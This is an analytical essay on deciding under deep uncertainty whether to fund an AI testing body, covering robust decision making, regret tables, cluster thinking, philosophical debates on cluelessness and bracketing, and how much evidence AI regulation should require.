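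The ten-year review led to larger changes, listed in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Barrier moved from 2065 to 2050. The deadline for choosing what will replace or improve the Barrier moved from 2050 to 2040, to allow enough time for planning before the new arrangement has to work in 2070. The options had also become closer in cost and benefit, so committing to the favourite in 2012 might have been a mistake, and the Agency kept all of them open.

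Even this plan may have reacted too slowly. The Greenwich Wire (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that officials have told ministers the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. The latest safe date for a decision is the date of need minus the time the work takes:

2060 − 30 = 2030, or 2050 − 30 = 2020.

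On the most pessimistic figures, the decision was due six years ago, but the deadline in the 2023 plan is 2040. The Agency has said publicly that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

Staff make some of the extra closures to relieve river flooding further upstream, although the Barrier's designers meant it to stop tides. The Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* warns that if staff keep closing it this often, it won't stop tides reliably enough. A testing body could become less reliable in a similar way if governments asked a small team of biological-weapons specialists to check every new AI product.

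The time between reviews also has to suit the speed of change. At 4.5 millimetres a year, the sea rises by about 2 centimetres between five-yearly reviews. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At the lower rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

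The foundation could write a trigger into its grant. For example, if fewer than half of the leading companies give the testers access within two years, the remaining money could go towards securing a legal right of access. If such a law would take three years to pass and the foundation wants it in force by 2031, it has to act on what it knows in 2028, even if a company is promising to cooperate the following year.

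### Robust decision making

RAND, an American research institute, has developed a more formal method for planning under what its researchers call deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how likely different futures are. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

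Their Scientific American article criticizes ordinary analysis because analysts gravitate to the parts of a problem they understand well and avoid the rest. The same criticism applies to grant applications. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the alternative as using computers to stress-test strategies instead of trying to make better predictions.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out the method, a cycle of four steps. For the choice between a testing body and a law requiring AI companies to have a licence, the cycle might go as follows.

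1. **Set up the decision.** Analysts and decision-makers agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties, such as how soon dangerous models will arrive.
2. **Generate cases.** A computer model calculates how each option would perform in each plausible future. Three options and 1,000 sets of assumptions give 3,000 results.
3. **Find what the failures have in common.** The analysts might discover that the licensing law nearly always does badly when the danger comes from small models and the legislature takes more than four years to amend the law.
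4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** The decision-makers consider whether protection against those failures is worth what it costs. If they think of a better option at any point, they return to the first step.

They repeat the cycle until they settle on a strategy that performs acceptably across the futures they have examined. The third step is the most useful for governance work because it replaces a general worry about the future with specific conditions that people can investigate.

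### A worked choice between three options

To compare options across many futures, a planner needs a measure of robustness, such as regret. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between what the best available option would have yielded there and what the chosen option yields. A cautious planner can choose the option whose largest regret across those futures is smallest.

Suppose the foundation could support the testing body, campaign for the licensing law, or wait. It considers three possible futures: dangerous models arrive soon, they arrive slowly, or the law covers the wrong danger and companies spend years complying with it while the real problem develops elsewhere. The payoffs are invented.

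| Option | Danger comes soon | Danger comes slowly | Law covers wrong danger | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.67 | 4 |
| Licensing law | 10 | 9 | −4 | 5 | 9 |
| Waiting | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.67 | 10 |

With equal weights, the law has the highest average. But if it covers the wrong danger, the foundation gets −4 when it could have had 5 by waiting, a regret of 9. Waiting has a regret of 10 if danger comes soon. The testing body is never the best option, but its regret is at most 4, so a planner who minimises the largest possible regret chooses it.

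The law's higher average is also fragile. Equal weights imply a 33% chance that the law covers the wrong danger. If that chance is above 36%, and the other two futures split the rest equally, the testing body has the higher average. A foundation that can't tell 33% from 36% has good reason to consider more than the average. A funder who trusts the probabilities would object that the testing body produces 4 units less than the law in each of the two futures where the law works.

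The foundation then adds a future in which the testing body's clean reports reassure regulators about a model that turns out to be dangerous. In that future, the testing body yields −10 and the other two options yield 0. The testing body's largest regret rises to 10, while the law's is still 9, so the regret rule now favours the law even though no payoff in the original table has changed.

Regret in this form uses no probabilities, so a far-fetched future can change the decision as easily as a likely one. If the foundation leaves out false reassurance because it seems too improbable, it is still judging probability. The foundation also needs to defend its choice of rule, because a different cautious rule, choosing the option with the best worst case, would favour waiting once the fourth future is on the list.

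The rule's choice also depends on which options are listed. A planner might return to the three original futures and add a crash programme that yields 16 if danger comes soon and −20 otherwise. Its largest regret is 29, so no cautious planner would choose it. But it raises the best possible result if danger comes soon, which increases the testing body's regret in that future from 4 to 10. The law's largest regret remains 9, so adding an option that nobody wants changes the rule's choice from the testing body to the law. Before calculating regrets, a planner can guard against this by removing options that nobody would seriously adopt.

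The method can lead to a better option. Suppose somebody responds to the law's weakness by proposing a version that lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. This might yield 8 if danger comes soon, 7 if it comes slowly and 2 if the law covers the wrong danger. The average rises to 5.67 and the largest regret falls to 3, so the new version beats all three original options on both measures. It keeps that lead if it also yields 0 in the future with false reassurance. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives a similar example from climate policy, a "safety valve" that ensures emissions fall without letting the cost rise too far.

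### One chain of reasoning or several arguments

A plan can also be robust when several different arguments support it. In a 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, contrasted two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. The eight-link causal chain is an example. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several imperfect perspectives and limits how much each one can influence the result, especially when that perspective is very uncertain.

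The limit matters most when one argument produces an enormous number. Suppose a chain of guesses implies that the testing body has a one in a million chance of saving ten billion lives, or 10,000 lives on average. In sequence thinking, this figure would outweigh almost any doubt about the applicants. In cluster thinking, the foundation might score each perspective from −10 to 10 and weight them equally. If the chain scores 10, expert opinion 3, the record of similar bodies 4 and the danger of false reassurance −6, the average is a mildly favourable 2.75, and bad news about the applicants could still reverse that result.

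Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions but valued sequence thinking for generating ideas and clarifying disagreements. This division seems sensible because a written chain lets others see exactly which link they dispute, whereas someone who weighs several perspectives in her head can reach whatever answer she likes.

*A practical guide to long-term planning* recommends a version of cluster thinking in which officials combine calculations, expert opinion, strategic analysis and common sense, and become more confident as the results converge. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the arguments could fail separately. Suppose the foundation starts with even odds that the testing body will do good, and each of five arguments points in the right direction 70% of the time. If the arguments are independent and all five are favourable, the odds become

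(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1,

or about 99% in favour. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared mistake would make all five favourable whatever the truth. The same agreement then justifies only about 71%.

The arguments for the testing body could easily share a mistake. A causal model, a survey of specialists and the ordinary belief that information improves decisions may all depend on the assumption that someone who learns of a danger will hold the AI model back. If competition makes that impossible, all three arguments fail. Aviation's safety record may not provide separate support, because officials can ground an aircraft but may have no such power over an AI model.

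Assumption-based planning is a method for finding such mistakes. Planners identify the assumptions that could ruin a plan if they were wrong, then try to design one that would still work if any of them were. The foundation could ask what the testing body would achieve if no company ever delayed a release because of its reports. The body might still help hospitals and network operators prepare for a dangerous model, provided they received the reports in time. This argument depends on hospitals and network operators rather than companies, so it would add more to the foundation's confidence than a fourth reason to expect companies to cooperate.

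### Proposals from complexity theory

Some recent writers on AI governance draw similar advice from the study of complex systems, in which many parts influence each other and a small change can have large effects elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues argue that governments should be able to act early and on a large scale, should revise rules as conditions change, and should sometimes act before they have complete information.

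The argument for acting early relies on an analogy with pandemics. Closing a border does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Kolt and colleagues think AI failures might spread in the same way when companies build many products on one model or connect AI to power and water systems. The harm from delay would then multiply, while the burden of an early precaution would grow more slowly. If monthly harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every month, it reaches 64 units after six months, while a precaution that imposes a burden of 2 units a month has imposed 12 in total. If the harm stays at 1 unit a month, the precaution's burden is twice the harm it prevents. Deciding whether to act early therefore requires knowing whether the particular danger will spread, and Kolt and colleagues leave such questions about specific settings to future work.

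Kolt and colleagues also compare how easily governments can change four sets of AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets officials amend some provisions without rewriting the whole law, but it is unclear what information would lead them to add a use of AI to the high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues mostly approve of this vagueness, because nobody can foresee every situation.

The managers of the Thames plan know years ahead what they will measure and when they must review the plan, so it is harder for them to ignore bad news. An AI regulator could likewise decide in advance when it will review its plan and which facts it will publish, while leaving open how it will respond.

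Another drawback of flexibility is that a rule officials can easily improve is usually also easy to weaken or abolish. The 2023 US executive order on AI, one of the four examples, gave agencies considerable discretion, and a president could modify it without Congress. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An adaptive rule may therefore lose some of the persistence that makes long-run work valuable.

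Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulators who sort AI systems into risk categories wrongly assume that companies will stay in the category they are assigned. He wants regulators to treat each rule as provisional, map how the people affected will respond, test rules in simulations and monitor results across the whole system.

His main example is a rule against discrimination in automated hiring. Companies respond with the splitting described earlier, so each program passes its audit but the programs discriminate in combination. Small companies can't afford to comply and leave the market. The regulator sees complete paperwork and concludes that the rule is working.

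Paz's story is plausible but invented. He says the pattern recurs whenever regulators use this kind of approach, but he doesn't document a case. Kolt and colleagues don't test their recommendations on an AI regulator either. Both papers give reasons to expect fixed rules to go wrong, but neither offers evidence that adaptive rules do better. That would require comparing similar rules with and without regular reviews, and checking whether the reviews reduced harm or mainly gave companies more chances to lobby.

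### The causal knowledge that planners still need

Robust planning lets the foundation proceed without assigning a probability to each future or knowing which official will read a report in 2046. The foundation still needs some idea of how each option would work, because every payoff in the table of options is a causal claim, including the claim that the testing body does some good even when the law covers the wrong danger.

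However, the foundation doesn't need to know all the payoffs equally well. In the original three futures, the testing body's payoff if danger comes soon could fall from 6 to anything above 1 without changing the regret choice. Once false reassurance is added to the list of futures, the choice between the testing body and the original licensing law depends on whether false reassurance does more or less than 9 units of harm. So, as with the causal model, the most useful research is into what happens after a clean report, though it can't cover futures nobody has thought of.

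An adaptive plan also requires knowing what comes before failure. Flood engineers get years of warning from rising seas because they understand how sea level affects the height of a tidal surge. If AI companies learned to pass the tests without making their models safer, the foundation would see improving results right up to the accident. It would need a different signal, such as models that pass every published test but fail new ones the companies haven't seen. It would also need to know how long a response takes and whether anyone could undo the harm done in the meantime. Unlike a bad report, which can be corrected, a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded copies.

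## Whether unknown consequences defeat every justification

To count as robust, a plan only has to work acceptably in the futures the planner has listed. Some philosophers argue that an action's most important effects are usually missing from any such list, or described too loosely for anyone to tell whether they are good or bad. If they are right, the problem affects projects with a detailed causal chain as well as governance work with a vague one, and even the decision to keep the money.

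### Simple and complex cluelessness

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of many other people's journeys by a few seconds, and some of those people were going to conceive a child that day. They now conceive a different child, who lives a different life and has different descendants. Over thousands of years, these effects will almost certainly matter more than the help itself.

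Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. Helping the lady could lead to the birth of a dictator, but walking past her could just as plausibly do so. If both have the same probability, they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks exact equality is too strict a requirement, since someone who helps the lady is more likely to become her friend. He requires only that we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one choice to be substantially better than those of the other.

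A person faces complex cluelessness when they have some reasons to expect better effects from one action, other reasons to expect better effects from the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation that saves children from malaria. The donation may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

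The testing body has both kinds of unknown consequences. Its staff will delay strangers while travelling to work, which the foundation can ignore. But its reports may delay a careful company and help a careless one, and there is no matching reason to expect the same effect from refusing the grant. The foundation has to weigh that danger against the hope that the reports will stop a catastrophe.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

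Suppose the testing body is worth 20 units if it helps and −20 if it does harm. The trustee puts the chance that it helps at 35%. The chance of harm depends on things like how regulators react to clean reports, and she could defend any figure from 10% to 50%. The expected value is then somewhere between

0.35 × 20 − 0.50 × 20 = −3 units and 0.35 × 20 − 0.10 × 20 = 5 units.

The orthodox advice is to settle on a best guess. If she chooses 30%, the grant is worth 1 unit and she should make it, but at 36% its value is slightly negative. If she has no reason to prefer 30% to 36%, her decision depends on an arbitrary choice.

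Some philosophers would let her keep the whole set of probabilities she could defend, an approach known as imprecise probabilities. Under the maximality rule, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has applied to this problem, she may call one option better than another only if it is better under every probability assignment in the set. Here making the grant is better under some assignments and worse under others, so she can't call either option better.

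Now suppose the applicants negotiate a better contract, which adds 1 unit whatever the chance of harm. The range becomes −2 to +6, which still doesn't settle the sign. An improvement would have to exceed 3 units to do that. The absence of a verdict therefore differs from a tie, because if the original grant had been exactly as good as keeping the money, any improvement would have made it better. The trustee can still rank the two versions of the grant, since the new contract is 1 unit better at every probability, but she can't say whether either version is better than keeping the money.

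### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The trustee's range covers only the benefits and harms she has thought of. In a 2025 essay sequence, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the outcomes we haven't thought of make the range much wider. His term "unawareness" includes both outcomes that have never occurred to us and those we can describe only coarsely. "AI takes control", for example, describes an enormous number of possible worlds, some perhaps much better than others.

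DiGiovanni's argument concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He thinks that to prefer an action on that basis, they need some reason to expect that a better-informed version of themselves, able to add up all its consequences, would rate it higher. The balance of their reasons has to favour the action, though they don't need a formal calculation. He claims that our grasp of long-run outcomes is too coarse for this, so we have no justified preference of this kind between any two actions.

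In October 2025, Jim Buhler used the term *determinative unawareness* for cases in which outcomes the decision-maker hasn't thought of would change which option is better. His example is a woman deciding whether to donate to a campaign for solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Even if she knew the effects on the climate, the long-run result might depend on wars or technologies she has never imagined. Someone choosing a present for a friend also hasn't thought of countless consequences, but they don't matter to her goal.

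Unknown goods and unknown harms cancel out in the old lady's case because the evidence is the same on both sides, but the evidence in Buhler's case is uneven. The history of technology gives some reason to expect that unforeseen harms will exceed unforeseen benefits. On the other hand, people tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing, so they may have thought of too many objections to acting. There is no evidence that such reasons cancel out exactly.

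A commenter on *I can’t conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns ‘cancel out’* gives a more careful reply. He or she suggests that unknown considerations probably resemble the known ones, so on average the truth will lie in the direction the known ones indicate. Relying on the known considerations would often turn out wrong, but it would be better than guessing.

The reply works if the known considerations are something like a random sample. Suppose the foundation has found ten equally weighty considerations about the testing body, and seven are favourable. In a random sample, this would suggest that about 70% of all the considerations are favourable. But people who want to start an organization, or who enjoy thinking about AI tests, may notice favourable considerations more easily. If they are twice as likely to notice a favourable one, the odds in the whole collection are

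(7 / 3) / 2 = 7 to 6,

so about 54% are favourable. If they are three times as likely, only 44% are, and the balance has changed sides. Nobody knows how large this bias is, or even whether it favours action. DiGiovanni thinks it is especially hard to estimate because our ideas about the long run also depend on which people we happened to talk to and which arguments spread through our circles.

### Doubts about the goal and doubts about the work

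DiGiovanni describes two conditions that work toward an intermediate goal can fail to meet. The goal has outcome robustness if achieving it would make the world better even after accounting for unknown effects. The work has implementation robustness if it advances the goal, again after accounting for unknown effects. For the testing body, the goal might be that companies more often hold back or fix dangerous models.

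| Question | Reason for hope | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal good? | Fewer catastrophes and more time to make AI safe | Less careful countries or companies may take the lead |
| Does the body advance it? | It finds dangers that companies missed | Its clean reports may make regulators less watchful |

Being fairly confident about each question gives less assurance than one might expect. If the foundation is 70% sure of each answer, and the two are independent, the chance that the work does good is

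0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%.

The second term is the chance that two mistakes cancel out because the work sets back a goal that was harmful anyway. Even the 58% figure leaves out effects unrelated to the goal.

DiGiovanni works through an example about AI control, which means limiting the damage that AI systems could do even if they wanted to cause it. In one version, the work makes a lasting future run by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. A future run by well-meaning humans becomes 1 point more likely, one run by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and everything else 0.9 points more likely. The four futures have values of 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 on his scale, so the total effect is

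−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

If the well-meaning humans' future is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122, so the work does harm overall even though it reduces the chance of an AI takeover by just as much as before. DiGiovanni calls his inputs wild guesses, and many people would refuse to believe that a future run by well-meaning humans could be worth less than one run by rogue AI. But the total becomes negative once the human future is worth less than 1.42, which is still about twice as much as the AI future, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to well-meaning humans.

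DiGiovanni can therefore agree with MacAskill that anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must compare long-run futures, and conclude that nobody has a long-run justification for preventing a takeover.

### Passing the decision to later generations

Building capacity seems justified even if we can't foresee its consequences, because people in 2046 will know more than we do. Preserving options seems justified for a similar reason. If humanity avoids extinction and permanent dictatorship, our descendants can correct our mistakes.

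Buhler doesn't think this escapes the problem. Greater capacity is good in the long run only if later people use it to improve the world enough to make up for any harm done in giving it to them. That depends on questions like whether digital minds can suffer and how people will treat them. He argues that someone who can't tell whether humanity's survival does more good than harm also has no reason to think that making our descendants more capable does good.

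This objection is broader than the worry that capacity could be used for bad ends, because it applies even if every tester is honest and every official who reads the reports wants to protect the public.

Buhler grants that we understand the long run better than someone in 1800 did, but he compares this progress to starting a swim to Greenland from the southern tip of Argentina instead of from Antarctica. He and DiGiovanni also doubt that peace and wisdom, the aims Tomasik would have recommended in 1800, have such a good record. DiGiovanni points out that a stable civilization allowed factory farming to grow, and that dictators drew on ambitious philosophical ideas.

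The doubt about building capacity depends heavily on how sceptical one already is about the value of human survival. A trustee who is confident that humanity's future will be good on balance can accept much of what Buhler says about particular projects and still have a reason to build capacity. If she isn't confident, replacing a plan with a team of experts won't help, because that only postpones the judgement she can't make.

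### The catch-all and the missing objections

Greaves and MacAskill, defending longtermism, agree that our models are coarse and that a finer one might change the decision. But they compare this to not knowing how a coin will land. More information would often change a decision, and this doesn't make it irrational to decide with the information one has.

They also suggest treating everything we haven't thought of as a single "catch-all" state, with its own probability and value. Suppose the outcomes the trustee can describe have a total probability of 80% and an average value of 5 units. If the catch-all has an average value of *c*, the testing body's expected value is

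0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × *c* = 4 + 0.2*c*.

This is positive if *c* is above −20. She may well think that unknown effects can't be four times as bad, on average, as the known ones are good. But if the catch-all has a probability of 50%, the grant is worth 2.5 + 0.5*c*, and a *c* of −5 cancels the benefit.

The formula shows what she needs to judge, but it doesn't give a value for *c*. Buhler mainly objects that Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how to choose it. One proposal is to check how the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions turned out. That might work for a new drug, because there are many earlier drugs, but there are no completed cases of an action's total effect on the distant future. The comparison with a coin fails for a related reason, since people know how often coins land heads.

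Greaves and MacAskill could reply that she doesn't need a precise value for *c*, only a range that stays above the break-even point. They do think no reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire. So the two sides disagree about how wide the range is, and neither has a way to measure it.

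Other defenders of long-run work object that sceptics seldom specify the competing considerations. A serious effort to list the plausible ones at a sensible level of detail usually yields a manageable number, not the thousands on each side of any action that sceptics sometimes claim. The causal model for the testing body included about half a dozen ways to do harm, most of which could be investigated. Stories in which a good deed leads to disaster are also easy to invent, and most deserve very little weight.

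This is a good answer to someone who says there may be thousands of objections but hasn't looked for them. It is less effective against DiGiovanni, who claims that there are weighty reasons on both sides. His argument holds even if only a few large considerations are missing.

If that happens often, there should be clear examples. A forum post from July 2026, *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, asks for a case in which people had a narrow, confident estimate of an action's value, learned something new, and then had an equally confident estimate of the opposite sign. The clearest cases its author knows, like saving the young Hitler's life, involve simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni had suggested early efforts to warn people about advanced AI, which presumably looked clearly good at the time. The post's author doubts this, and guesses that most of the people involved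 had estimates with ranges that easily included zero.

The shortage of clear examples is some evidence that confident reversals are rare. But if the people who issued those warnings were unsure whether they were doing good or harm, that also fits DiGiovanni's view of long-run work. A defender of expected value would say they could still reasonably think the average was positive. The two sides disagree about whether those people were entitled to that average.

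### Why a fragile guess may still be usable

Lewis (2023) gives the fullest defence of best guesses in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. He agrees that long-run effects matter and that people have given them too little thought, but he thinks the right response is to assign a single probability and expect to revise it. He calls such a probability fragile. Another week's thought might well change a belief that there is a 50% chance that economic growth in poor countries is good for the long run, whereas it won't change the belief that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, which is therefore resilient.

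Lewis objects that the maximality rule lets any one member of the set prevent a verdict, even if the other ninety-nine of the trustee's hundred probabilities favour the testing body. He thinks this would make sense only if she had no idea which members were more plausible, and in practice she nearly always has some idea.

The rule can also stop people learning from evidence. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and keeps every possible opinion about it in her set. One of these opinions is as stubborn as if its holder had already seen 1 head and 9,999 tails. After 100 heads in a row, that member still puts the chance of heads at

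(1 + 100) / (10,000 + 100) = 1%.

Her range hardly changes however many times she flips the coin, because equally stubborn members remain on the other side. Likewise, a trustee with a few stubborn members in her set would never learn whether clean reports make regulators careless, even from a series of good studies.

She can leave out the most stubborn members, but then she has to decide where the set ends. In the earlier example, the range of −3 to +5 depended on an upper limit of 50% on the chance of harm. With a limit of 34%, the lowest expected value would be 0.2 units, and the grant would be the better choice on every member. If she can't defend 30% over 36% as a best guess, it is hard to see how she can defend 50% over 34% as a limit. Lewis admits that single probabilities raise a similar problem, but he thinks it is less severe because one extreme possibility doesn't determine the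 answer.

His evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he put the chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the start of 2019 at 10%, having looked into almost none of the details. None did. This gave him a Brier score, a measure of error on which lower is better, of

(0.1 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02,

whereas an answer of 50% would have scored 0.5. Across all his forecasts he averaged about 0.23, and the typical forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. Someone who refused to give any figure because the subject was too complicated would have thrown away useful information.

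This is strong evidence that people can make useful guesses before they can justify them properly. It applies directly to the nearer links in the testing body's chain, such as whether companies will grant access. It is much weaker evidence that people can guess whether those links lead to a better world in the long run. Forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right, and Lewis accepts that nobody can check guesses about the distant future that way. He and DiGiovanni both regard the difference as one of degree, but DiGiovanni thinks it is large enough to leave it undetermined whether the overall effects of our actions are good or bad.

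On Lewis's view, the foundation should think for longer before deciding if more thought would help, and otherwise act on its best guess, however uncertain. Muehlhauser's years of discussion suggest that more thought would now help little with some questions about long-run effects.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a forum post from August 2026, compares the whole challenge to radical scepticism. Someone who refused to believe anything she couldn't prove to a determined sceptic would believe almost nothing, not even that the external world exists. The comparison is a fair warning against demanding proof, but DiGiovanni says he asks only for more reason to believe that an action is better than that it is worse, not for proof or even a worked-out theory. Most people can give such a reason for believing in the external world. It is less obvious what reason they could give for believing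 that the testing body will make things better rather than worse over the next million years.

### Which remote effects count

Friederich suggests that people can disregard some remote effects because of how their actions cause them. He borrows a distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A causal relation is sensitive if small changes in circumstances would break it. Pressing a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so that relation is fairly insensitive. Helping the old lady leads to a particular child's birth only because countless other things also happened exactly as they did.

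He doesn't deny that the child's birth is an effect of helping the lady, though a footnote mentions the view that such sensitive relations aren't really causal. He claims that sensitively caused effects aren't ethically relevant. The helper is only one of a vast number of people whose actions were equally necessary for the birth, and if they were all responsible for everything that followed, the idea of responsibility would be useless. Less sensitive effects still count, however remote they are.

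This distinction lets the foundation ignore the possibility that a tester will meet her husband at work and become the grandmother of a tyrant. The foundation must still consider that a regulator might wrongly trust clean reports, which could happen in many different circumstances. The distinction therefore leaves most of the difficult worries unresolved.

The ethical basis for ignoring effects that depend on many coincidences is also open to question. If only consequences matter, a death is just as bad however many coincidences led to it. Greaves gives a better reason to ignore such effects, which is that they are as likely after one choice as after the other. Friederich's own example of a traveller at an unmarked fork shows that Greaves's reason can apply when the other does not. Whether she catches her boat depends reliably on which road she takes, but she has no reason to prefer either,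 so her cluelessness is simple.

He thinks complex cluelessness is manageable for charities with near-term aims. When people worry that bed nets might distort local markets or make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, researchers can study the charity's record. GiveWell did so and concluded that none of the side effects it examined was likely to outweigh the benefits.

Greaves has instead recommended choosing projects aimed at the long run from the start, such as reducing extinction risk. Friederich argues that this can make the problem worse. Cutting nuclear stockpiles might make a first strike more tempting by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate. A safety-minded group that tries to stay ahead of careless AI developers might hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. These effects are reliable enough to count, but it is hard to predict how they will combine. He allows that such work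 may still be worth doing if the present is an unusually dangerous time, but not as a way to avoid cluelessness.

### What a more detailed causal chain would settle

Friederich gives a clear, detailed causal chain for research on solar geoengineering. Scientists learn whether it is feasible, tell policymakers and draw up plans. Governments then put particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and the Earth becomes cooler than it would have been. But once politicians regard geoengineering as an option, they may try less hard to cut emissions, and the research could make the world warmer. The particles would also change rainfall.

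Adding detail to the six steps wouldn't reveal those side effects. Somebody has to ask what else each step might cause, and people can only identify effects they can imagine. A small trial may not answer that question either, because the trial itself could weaken support for cutting emissions.

A planner could not evaluate every possible future by sorting them into categories that leave no gaps. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether AI progress is fast and whether governments cooperate, produce 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. Nobody could estimate a value for each category, and each would still contain many different futures.

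Detail can still make a considerable difference to the part that people do understand. Suppose a study of how regulators treat clean reports reduces the highest chance of harm that the trustee could defend from 50% to 30%. The range for the testing body then goes from −3 to +5 units to

0.35 × 20 − 0.30 × 20 = 1 unit up to 5 units.

The consequences she has thought of add up to between +1 and +5 units, so their total is positive. If she adds unknown consequences worth anywhere from −10 to +10 units, the range becomes −9 to +15, and the total could again be positive or negative.

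Unknown consequences are a poor reason to insist on a traced chain. A trustee who rejects the testing body because unknown effects might reverse its value would have to reject a project with a complete eight-link chain on the same grounds. She can still ask for a chain because it might expose a bad link. That is a reason to investigate the links that could make the project harmful overall, but not to prefer projects that are easier to describe.

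### If the challenge succeeds

If DiGiovanni is right, the foundation should suspend judgement about whether the testing body makes the long run better or worse. It shouldn't conclude that refusing the grant is safer, because refusing also has unknown consequences. If it considers only the total effect on the world, the foundation has no reason to prefer either choice, so it may make the grant or refuse it.

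It can then choose on other grounds, such as the people an early warning might protect next year, or duties that don't depend on adding up all consequences. Some people would rather bet that long-run comparisons are possible, since they think nothing is lost if the bet fails. Buhler points out that a failed bet could lose the good the money would have done, as judged by a standard that still gives guidance.

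Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach, called bracketing, in 2025. The decision-maker sets aside the consequences she is clueless about and acts on the rest. If the testing body clearly helps people over the next ten years, and she can't tell whether its later effects are good or bad on balance, she funds it. She makes no claim about what the later effects add up to, so she isn't assuming that they cancel out.

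The difficulty is deciding how to divide the consequences. Suppose the testing body brings its own country 2 units of benefit. It also shifts the lead in AI between two other countries by an unknown amount *u*, anywhere from −10 to +10 units. One of them gains *u*. The other loses *u* and a further 5 units because it reacts by cutting its own safety rules. Considered separately, neither country's result has a clear sign, so the trustee sets both aside and funds the body for its 2 units. Considered together, they come to

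*u* + (−*u* − 5) = −5 units,

which is clearly bad, and she refuses the grant. Defenders of bracketing have to say which grouping is right. One suggestion is to judge effects person by person, since people are the ones who benefit or suffer. But a long-run project may clearly help some future people and clearly harm others, and comparing the two groups brings the original problem back.

Another option is to revise the rule for comparing ranges. In August 2026 Magnus Vinding suggested that one action can be better than another to a degree, even when the ranking differs between members of the set. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The testing body's range of −3 to +5 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 4. Keeping the money has a value of 0, so the degree is 1 / 4 = 0.25. With the better contract it is 2 / 4 =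 0.5, so the improvement that made no difference under the maximality rule strengthens the case for the grant. But if the original range should have started at −5, its midpoint is 0 and so is the degree, which means neither choice is better under the formula.

Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition that drew 76 responses to DiGiovanni's argument. The three judges withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive criticism or a new solution, and said the entries hadn't significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges and the other two had also written on cluelessness, so their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

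## How much evidence AI policy should require

A government deciding whether to regulate AI cannot predict the future any better than the foundation can. But because it can force people to obey, it owes them a better explanation than the foundation does. Since 2024, researchers and politicians have disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

The disagreement became prominent with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety commitments. Several members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. When he vetoed the bill, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements as examples of a wider movement for "evidence-based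 AI policy", whose supporters want to avoid drastic commitments until the evidence is compelling.

### The case for a high standard

The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made an academic case for this view in 2024. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". That condition leaves governments free to take smaller steps on weaker evidence.

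What counts as evidence differs between fields. Health officials rely mainly on randomized trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical forecasts. AI policy has no settled practice, and supporters of the approach want to create one. They are especially interested in *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 determined amateurs could make a certain poison with a search engine, and 25 could with an AI model. The marginal risk is 5 in 1,000, and rules for AI companies would not remove the risk from the other 20.

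By early 2025, there was good evidence that AI was already contributing to scams, sexual images of people who hadn't consented, biased decisions and loss of privacy. The evidence was only partial for large job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems, and experts made very different predictions about them.

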